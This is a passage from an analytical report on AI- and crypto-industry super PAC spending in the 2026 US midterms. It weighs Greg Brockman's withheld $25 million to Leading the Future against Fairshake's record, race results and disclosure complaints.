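Brockman could not have forced the super PAC to return the money, but he could have asked, and a public request would have embarrassed the group even if it refused. He could also have publicly named the campaigns he opposed. His only known criticisms are the general remark in May and his complaint to staff about the effect on OpenAI. His spokesperson declined to comment when Reuters asked in October.

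Brockman's silence was most misleading between June and the end of September, when OpenAI was asking Congress for binding rules and politicians could still expect its president to pay the second $25 million. A short public statement would have corrected that impression without any refund.

### OpenAI's plans after the election

Two days before the election, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that OpenAI was preparing another campaign for federal rules. It planned to start during the lame-duck session, between the election and the arrival of the new Congress on January 3. Lehane and his team had been collecting proposals since August, some new and some repackaged.

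The main safety proposal was "speed limits", mandatory safeguards to keep people in control of the most powerful systems. Lehane promised a more aggressive effort to persuade Congress but did not say what the limits would be or who would enforce them. OpenAI also planned to propose state laws giving communities more say over data centres, which it wanted to rename "AI compute campuses".

The timing lends some support to Blaettler's accusation. VandeHei and Allen expected Democrats to win the House and be tougher on AI companies, and they described OpenAI's plans as an attempt to "get in sync with the new Washington". But Lehane said the company was responding to "rapidly advancing capabilities". Both explanations are plausible, and OpenAI had been asking for binding rules since June, well before the election was near.

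A real bill would be a better test than another set of proposals. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", even if the company would have written it differently. If Leading the Future opposed such a bill, Brockman would have to decide whether to say publicly that the group he had helped fund was wrong.

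## The crypto industry's super PAC as model and yardstick

Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which looked almost unbeatable after the 2024 election. When the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future in 2025, they were backing a method that had apparently just worked. Fairshake's results are therefore a natural standard for judging what another $25 million might have bought, though by November 2026 those results looked much less impressive.

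### How the method works

Fairshake starts by raising a very large fund long before the election. Most of its money comes from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The crypto company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz are also major backers. Fairshake had $141 million in the bank in July 2025, according to Associated Press' *Crypto spent millions to defeat Sherrod Brown and elect allies*, and $193 million at the start of 2026, according to Texas Tribune (2026). The money can influence politicians before any of it is spent, because they don't know whom Fairshake will target. In May 2026 Fairshake still hadn't said which races it would enter, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026).

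It then spends heavily against a few opponents. In 2024 its main target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and often criticised crypto. The industry spent more than four times as much on his race as on any other Senate contest.

Much smaller sums go to likely winners in both parties. In October 2026 Fairshake announced that it would support 32 House candidates, 19 Republicans and 13 Democrats. *Issue 111* (White, 2026) pointed out that all 32 were incumbents and all but four had safe seats. Three from each party were to get $1 million, according to *Crypto PACs’ House targets raise eyebrows* (Mueller and Wu, 2026). The other 26 match the number of seats where crypto super PACs spent almost exactly $150,000 each, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). These sums rarely change a result, but they reward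 allies such as French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee.

The adverts seldom mention crypto. This makes sense because few voters choose a candidate on that issue, and 55% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that crypto was a "very risky" investment. A super PAC can instead attack an opponent over whatever subject works best in each state.

The last step depends on lawmakers believing they might be targeted next, because the network could not afford to spend $40 million against every critic. After Brown lost in 2024, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Brown sounded more accommodating when he ran again. He called crypto "a part of America's economy", though he still wanted protection for people who used it.

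### Fairshake's record in 2024

Crypto super PACs spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections. Around $40 million went into Ohio, and about $10 million each helped the Democrats Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona win Senate seats. Fairshake claimed that 91% of its candidates had won.

Fairshake spokesman Josh Vlasto said Brown would be leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts", Common Dreams reported. Tim Scott, the Republican who took over the Banking Committee, seemed to agree when he thanked the audience at an industry conference in August 2025 for "getting rid of Sherrod Brown". By then Congress had passed the Genius Act, which set rules for stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the dollar.

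Brown lost by just over 3.5 percentage points, a margin small enough that $40 million could have made the difference. But Donald Trump was also at the top of the ballot that year. Fairshake and Scott both had reasons to credit the money, because Fairshake wanted lawmakers to fear it and Scott was speaking to its donors.

### Why a win rate misleads

After the 2026 election a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, made a separate count that covers 92 races:

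| What is counted | Fairshake's result in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Races where its candidate was the clear or likely favourite | Won 74 of 74 |
| Competitive races | Won 10 of 18, or 56% |
| Both kinds together | Won 84 of 92, or 91% |
| Money | About half of $154.5 million backed losers |

The overall percentage is high because a safe seat counts as much as a close one. Suppose a super PAC spends $20 million on two close races and wins one of them, for a win rate of 50%. If it then spends another $2.7 million supporting 18 incumbents who would have won anyway, at $150,000 each, its win rate rises to 19 out of 20, or 95%.

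Fairshake's actual spending is just as lopsided. At $150,000 each, 26 seats cost about $3.9 million, while the network spent more than $55 million on Ohio. Because the win rate weights every race equally, the result is recorded as 26 wins and one loss.

Crypto super PACs also spent money on more seats, up from 67 in 2024 to 100 in 2026, while the median amount per seat fell from $817,000 to $367,000. For crypto and AI super PACs combined, safe bets accounted for 61% of the races and 18% of the money.

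White is a critic of the industry, and her count depends on how she classifies the races. She uses ratings from Cook, an independent forecaster, for general elections and polls for primaries. Reclassifying a few races would change the 56%. However, an early Reuters count shows a similar pattern. *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) reports that Fairshake had won 29 of the 34 races it spent on, but only three of the six House races where it spent $1 million or more. Several races were still undecided at that point.

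Counting dollars is also flawed, because one race dominates the total. If Fairshake's candidate had won in Ohio, the share of its money spent on losers would have fallen from about half to roughly 15%. Neither measure shows whether the spending changed any votes, since adverts can narrow a candidate's loss or be unnecessary for a win.

The industry did better in primaries than in general elections. Its super PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million went to winners. In competitive general elections, Fairshake lost three races out of four. Money may matter more in primaries because voters are choosing within one party and often know little about the candidates.

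Fairshake's spending did not always succeed, even in primaries. Fortune (2026) reported that it spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, the lieutenant governor of Illinois, who was running for a Senate seat, and that it and an affiliate spent millions more on her two main rivals. Stratton won the Democratic primary by nearly eight points and the seat in November.

### Sherrod Brown's return

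In 2026 Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat, which JD Vance had left to become vice president. His opponent was Jon Husted, the Republican appointed to fill it. Press accounts give several figures for the crypto money in this race, and two of the figures for Ohio happen to be about $40 million:

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About $40 million | All crypto super PAC spending on Brown's 2024 race |
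| More than $40 million | Crypto super PACs' support for Husted in 2026 |
| $24 million | Their spending against Brown in 2026 |
| About $64 million | The two 2026 sums together |
| More than $55 million | Fairshake's own spending on the 2026 race by late October |

The split between support and opposition comes from Grigera Naón's *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (2026). Fairshake's own total comes from Political Wire's *Crypto Megadonors Up Spending to Beat Sherrod Brown* (2026), which quotes Politico.

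Brown won decisively. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) wrote that the industry had never spent as much on a single race and argued that lawmakers now had much less reason to fear Fairshake.

Brown might have won by more if crypto had stayed out, so the result does not prove that the adverts had no effect. The simplest explanation for both of his races is that the national mood mattered more than the money. The industry opposed him both times, but he lost in a good year for Republicans and won in a good year for Democrats, who took both the House and the Senate in November. If that is right, Fairshake got too much credit in 2024, and Brown's return is weak evidence that its spending had become less effective. Fairshake's loss still weakens its threat to spend against politicians, because they can now point to someone who survived it.

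Fairshake's hold on Congress had already weakened by then. The industry's main goal was the Clarity Act, a bill on how the government should regulate digital assets, and in September the Senate blocked it. The bill got 49 of the 60 votes it needed, and no Democrat voted for it, as White noted in *Activity tagged "crypto lobby"*. It failed even though the industry's super PACs were spending more than in 2024.

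Fairshake also found it hard to stay on good terms with both parties. In May Republicans were angry that it hadn't committed to helping them. In October sceptics pointed out that its list had more Republicans than Democrats in tough races. Across the whole election, crypto super PACs spent $125.5 million to benefit Republicans and $45 million to benefit Democrats. They spent at most about $1 million on any Democrat in a general election, a tenth of what Slotkin and Gallego had each received.

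Two weeks after the vote, crypto lobbyists were trying to repair relations with Democrats and meeting resentment, according to Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026). People in the industry were also arguing among themselves about whether the super PAC campaign had been too aggressive. EconoTimes' *Brown’s Ohio Win Is a Setback for Crypto, Digital Chamber Says* (2026) reported that the Digital Chamber, a crypto trade group, called Brown's return a major setback.

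### The industry's defence

Geoff Vetter, Fairshake's spokesman in 2026, pointed to Nebraska, where the network spent about $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent, and the Republican senator Pete Ricketts kept his seat. Ricketts sits on the Banking Committee and voted for the Clarity Act. In Kentucky, Andy Barr also won a Senate seat, after crypto super PACs spent nearly $8 million supporting him in the Republican primary. A network that wants allies on the right committees may reasonably care more about a few useful wins like these than about its average result.

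In 2025, Armstrong's defence was that crypto owed its power to voters, not to the money. He told the Associated Press that many Americans use crypto and want rules for it, and that there was "no constituency" for opposing it. Ownership is fairly common among men under 50, about a quarter of whom told Gallup they owned some. But if Brown's defeat showed what voters thought of crypto, his victory two years later must count as well. The adverts also rarely mentioned crypto, which makes it hard to attribute the results to support for it.

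Stu Alderoty, Ripple's chief legal officer, made a better argument shortly before the results, when he said the industry's position compared with two years earlier was "night and day". The Genius Act is still law regardless of who represents Ohio. Because the industry wants legislation, it should judge its spending by the bills that pass. By that standard, Fairshake's spending may have helped pass one important bill but later failed to get another passed.

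### What Leading the Future copied

Campaign Legal Center described the AI industry's donors as "closely tracking" the crypto model. Vlasto, Chris Lehane and Andreessen Horowitz had all helped Fairshake before they helped Leading the Future. Moore reported that Leading the Future borrowed the structure, the large opening fund and the idea of publishing scorecards that rate candidates, as the Coinbase-founded group Stand With Crypto had done. It also singled out one prominent opponent, Alex Bores, as a warning to others.

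Ron Conway, a technology investor who gives heavily to Democrats, had donated $500,000 to the crypto network Fairshake. He broke with it in August 2024 because it had bought $12 million of adverts supporting Brown's opponent just as Conway was about to meet the Senate Democratic leader about crypto legislation. A year later he was among Leading the Future's first supporters.

Conway's complaint resembles Brockman's reported objection to the attack on Bores. Both men wanted friendly laws but objected when the network attacked a politician. The method relies on such attacks to frighten lawmakers, so a network that stops making them to keep its donors loses much of its leverage.

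### What was different about AI

Leading the Future's industry was less popular than Fairshake's. Many Americans distrust crypto, but those who don't buy it can mostly ignore it. Data centres are harder to ignore, and 70% of Americans oppose building one in their area, mainly for environmental and quality-of-life reasons, according to a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center. Fairshake could avoid mentioning crypto and expect few voters to ask who was paying for its adverts. Candidates backed by AI money were more likely to face that question from voters who already disliked the industry.

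The other difference was that AI companies and their staff funded both sides, whereas Fairshake faced no rival network of similar size that wanted strict crypto laws. Super PACs spent $79 million in the AI races. Leading the Future's committees spent a little under half of that, and Public First and other groups spent the rest.

This makes it much harder to scare lawmakers. A senator who criticised crypto in 2024 risked an expensive opposing campaign and could not count on anyone to match it. Calling for AI regulation in 2026 might draw the same kind of attack, but a candidate who did so could also hope for millions of dollars in support, which Bores received.

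## What Leading the Future achieved in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future never received the Brockmans' second $25 million, but its super PACs still raised about $81 million, spent about $37 million on congressional races and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. The candidates it backed in safe seats won, as they would have done anyway, but the candidate it spent most on in a competitive November race lost.

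### How much it raised and spent

Several totals circulated after the election, and some of them cover more groups than Leading the Future.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $80.8 million | Money the network's super PACs raised |
| About $37 million | Spending by its three advertising committees up to November |
| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs, on every side, in 68 House and Senate seats |
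| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First together, primaries |
| $8.5 million | Leading the Future and Public First together, general election up to late October |
| $7.4 million | Leading the Future alone, general election up to October 26 |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future alone, whole general election |

The $79 million comes from Molly White's tracker and is the easiest to misread, since it is about twice what Leading the Future spent.

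If about $10 million of the network's $37 million went to the general election, about $27 million, or nearly three-quarters, went to primaries. That fits an earlier count by OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks political money, which found that Leading the Future had spent $23.5 million by late June (WYSU, 2026). Public First's committees had spent $16.6 million by then, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

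Advertising accounts for only part of the network's spending. The network raised $80.8 million and kept just over $20 million, so it must have spent about $60 million, roughly $23 million more than the three committees put into congressional races. Some of that difference went to state politics. WYSU reported that the network funded a PAC supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida. Some presumably also went to consultants, polling and staff.

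### Mostly safe seats

In the general election, Leading the Future spent little and avoided close races. By October 26 it had put $7.4 million into general election races while holding $34 million in cash across its committees. Sledge found that only 5% of direct spending by the AI super PACs Leading the Future and Public First combined had gone to contested general election races, which comes to about $3 million.

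Leading the Future's network had put 31% of its general election money into races that the analytics site FiftyPlusOne rated competitive, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's article. That was about $2.3 million, nearly all of it for one candidate, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina.

Spending on safe seats can still be useful to the industry. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge suggested that the network might just want a few friends in Congress, since members who can stop a regulation may be as valuable as members who can pass a law. A grateful incumbent will be voting in January even if the adverts didn't change the result. But this benefit is hard to verify, because an incumbent who votes the industry's way may have planned to do so anyway.

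Money can also affect who holds a safe seat if it is spent before the primary, because the Republican nominee in a strongly Republican district usually goes to Congress. Leading the Future's Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $372,000 on an advert for Chris Gober, a candidate in Texas, and The Texas Tribune (2026) wrote that it helped him win the nomination. The advert called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China. The network probably had more influence through primaries like this one than through anything it did in the autumn.

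### The wins it claimed

Leading the Future made most of its claims of success in the spring. Fox News reported that the super PAC was "fresh off a string of primary wins" when it pledged $1.5 million to three more Republicans: Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa. All three were running in districts that Republicans held and usually won easily, but each faced a contested primary.

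Of the 28 congressional candidates Leading the Future had backed, 25 had won their primaries by the end of June, Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost his in Illinois, and two were still waiting for theirs. That record looks very good, but it has the same fault as Fairshake's win rate.

Fortune wrote in March that the AI and crypto industries had "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries, although much of the losing money there came from crypto. After the New York primary in June, Fortune looked at 35 elections and concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their spending. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told the magazine it was too early to call any of the strategies a complete success or failure.

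### Graham, Flint and the other close races

The industry spent more on Graham than on any other candidate in a competitive general election race. American Mission and Building the Future, the network's committee for candidates who favour data centres, spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews by 51.1% to 46.7%. White put the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million across her primary runoff and the general election. The published accounts don't explain the $700,000 difference, which may come from late filings.

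Andrews used the support against Graham, calling her "Data Center Darline". The money may have lost Graham some votes as well as winning her others, and the result can't show which effect was larger.

The network helped Flint win the Republican nomination in a Montana district that looked safe, but he conceded to the Democrat Sam Forstag in November. In North Carolina, Laurie Buckhout also won a Republican primary with the network's help and then lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis.

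The table sets these races beside several that Public First entered. The amounts for Buckhout and Marques were spent in their primaries.

| Race | Network | Money | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
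| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

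In these contests, about 4% of Leading the Future's money was on the winning side, compared with about a third of Public First's. Including the New York primary reverses the ranking, because Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who lost, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future's share then rises to 59% and Public First's falls to 5%.

Neither network can fairly claim to have beaten the other. The comparison depends on one primary, whose winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The two networks opposed each other directly in Florida, where Moskowitz beat Singer although Public First spent more than three times as much as Leading the Future. Moskowitz was a Democratic incumbent in a strong year for Democrats, which probably helped him more than either network's adverts.

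### How others judged the results

Most published assessments were unfavourable. Chow (2026) wrote in TIME's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI super PACs had struggled to turn their spending into victories. According to Stan's summary of its article, WIRED reported that the general election money had gone mostly to safe seats and concluded that the network had not had much effect on the midterms.

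White's first tally after the election was harsher. Crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, and had spent $74.7 million on those losses. This tally is a poor measure of Leading the Future's own results, because most of the $74.7 million was crypto money in Ohio, and several of the other losses, including the Senate races in Maine and Michigan, involved a different AI group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future. Nine days after that tally, White (2026) wrote in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* that crypto and AI super PACs had gone undefeated in races their candidates were always going to win, but that most of their money in competitive races had backed losers.

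Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It had an obvious interest in that reading, and Sataua's list shows that most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. If voters had been rejecting only the campaign against regulation, candidates backed by the pro-regulation side should have done better.

### Payments through Delaware companies

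Voters could look up how much Leading the Future spent for or against a candidate, but they could not always find out who did the work. The network paid more than $30 million to newly created companies in Delaware, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's article. American Mission reported paying $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group from December 2025. Think Big, the Democratic arm, paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. The services included making adverts, placing them and giving advice.

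These payments total $38.7 million, about $4 million more than the two committees spent on races according to White's tracker. The companies' consulting work or advance payments for adverts could explain the difference.

Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC in May, alleging that the arrangement broke the rule requiring committees to disclose the consultants, pollsters and advertisers they pay. If Summit Ridge hired a production firm to film an advert, for example, the FEC report would name only Summit Ridge. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Center, suggested that some vendors may not want the public to know they worked for the network.

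Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. Campaigns commonly buy advertising through an agency, so the complaint depends partly on whether the two companies do real work or only pass money on. Nobody has established that they broke the law, and the FEC could not rule on the matter in October because it had too few commissioners.

The complaint concerns where the money went, not where it came from.

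### Whether another $25 million would have changed the results

The network held $34 million in October. It chose to spend only about $10 million on the whole general election and kept just over $20 million, which it would have had to spend before it needed the Brockmans' second gift.

In North Carolina, Guardrails Alliance, the smaller super PAC that several OpenAI employees had supported, spent $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election. Leading the Future had helped her win her primary and could easily have matched that sum, but according to Sledge's analysis, Graham's was the only competitive general election race it had spent money on by late October. Buckhout lost by about three percentage points.

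The missing payment could still have made the network cautious, even though it appeared to have plenty of money. Its directors might have spent their existing money more freely if they had been sure of another $25 million.

The dates give only limited support to the idea that losing the Brockmans' money caused Leading the Future's retreat. The Brockmans had already missed the March deadline when the central committee sent another $20 million to its two main arms in the second quarter, and the campaign against Bores continued until late June. The retreat came after the primaries, when AI money had become a liability for candidates. Public First, which was unaffected by Brockman's decision, also spent only $1.1 million in the autumn by October 26. The comparison is imperfect, because Public First's super PACs had much less cash in the summer.

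#### A weaker threat

Another $25 million would have raised the network's October balance from $34 million to $59 million, a sum that might have frightened more politicians.

However, politicians did not know until September 30 that Brockman had decided not to pay, so for most of the campaign the strength of the threat depended on what the network had announced.

Even so, the threat failed to frighten some of its intended targets. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, had resisted White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill. Axios reported in June that he had attacked AI super PACs during his campaign for the state Senate and won, and he promised to keep working on AI policy. Utah is only one case, and a state candidate had less to fear from a network that concentrated on Congress. But by the autumn Sledge saw congressional candidates competing to look like the stronger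 supporter of AI safety. More of them would have avoided the subject if the threat had been working.

#### Other donors

Brockman's withdrawal could also have discouraged other potential donors, who may have wondered what OpenAI's president knew that they didn't.

Large donations to the central committee had already stopped by then. The last one on record arrived in February, four months before Brockman's message to staff and more than seven months before the public learned of it. Potential donors may have heard privately that the Brockmans' payment was late, but there is no public evidence that this stopped anyone from giving. The network's large cash balance was also a good reason not to give, whatever Brockman did.

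#### Lost prestige and Altman's remark

The network lost some prestige as well as the money, because Brockman was its most prominent connection to a leading AI company. Its rivals quickly made use of his departure. In late October Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, a spokesman for Public First, told Sledge: "Leading the Future is going dark. Its biggest backers are walking away." This was an exaggeration, since Brockman had said he had no plans to give more, but Andreessen Horowitz, the largest donor, had not announced that it was leaving.

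Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made matters worse for the network in early October by saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working, as Stan paraphrased him. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) reported the remark on October 5, five days after Brockman's decision became public. Altman's remark went further than OpenAI's post in June, which had said only that the super PAC did not speak for the company.

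He said it four weeks before the election, so he was judging the primaries and the public's reaction. He also had an interest in separating OpenAI from an unpopular group. Still, neither of OpenAI's two best-known leaders was now defending the network, which may have made its help less attractive to politicians. But the network had cut back its spending on contested races before either man's views were public.

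#### The Democratic year and data centres

Larger forces explain the November losses better than the absence of one donor. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and groups with far more money than Leading the Future could not protect Republican candidates. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* calculated how much of each group's general election spending supported winners, counting money spent against losers as well:

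| Group | Side | Spending in decided races | Share on the winning side |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLF PAC | Republican, Senate | $345.1 million | 3% |
| CLF | Republican, House | $221.5 million | 4% |
| WinSenate | Democratic, Senate | $281.5 million | 100% |
| HMP | Democratic, House | $275.8 million | 91% |

These groups concentrate on close races, so their results are much more extreme than those of a group that supports safe incumbents. They can be compared with Leading the Future's close races, where its three Republicans in the earlier table lost and its one Democrat won. This is the expected pattern if the candidates' party mattered more than the adverts.

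Republicans also lost Senate races in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, where White lists no money from Leading the Future, so Graham's defeat in South Carolina doesn't need a special explanation. Rich donors with other interests also did badly. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. President Trump's super PAC, which had received the Brockmans' other $25 million, spent $471 million and ended with almost nothing left, according to Political Wire.

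Opposition to data centres was a separate problem that more money could have made worse. On election day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reported. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had helped. Guardrails Alliance commissioned the poll, and people often overstate how much a single fact would change their vote. But even if the real effect was much smaller, a large advertising campaign in a close race would have given the opponent something to attack, as happened in Graham's race.

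The second $25 million would probably not have changed who won any seat in Congress. The best argument to the contrary is that some races, including Buckhout's, were close, and the network could have taken more risks with more money. But it already had the money to help Buckhout and did not use it.

### The money left for the next election

Brockman's withdrawn donation most clearly affected how much money Leading the Future had left over. With the second $25 million and the same spending, it would have finished with about $45 million instead of just over $20 million.

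Leading the Future does not appear to have announced plans for 2028. The $20 million is enough to keep operating and to enter some early primaries, where modest sums were most useful in 2026. But it is much less than the $193 million Fairshake had at the start of 2026, and too little to threaten many politicians at once. To rebuild the fund it had at its launch, the network would need new donors or more money from Andreessen Horowitz, which has already supplied two-thirds of what the central committee raised.
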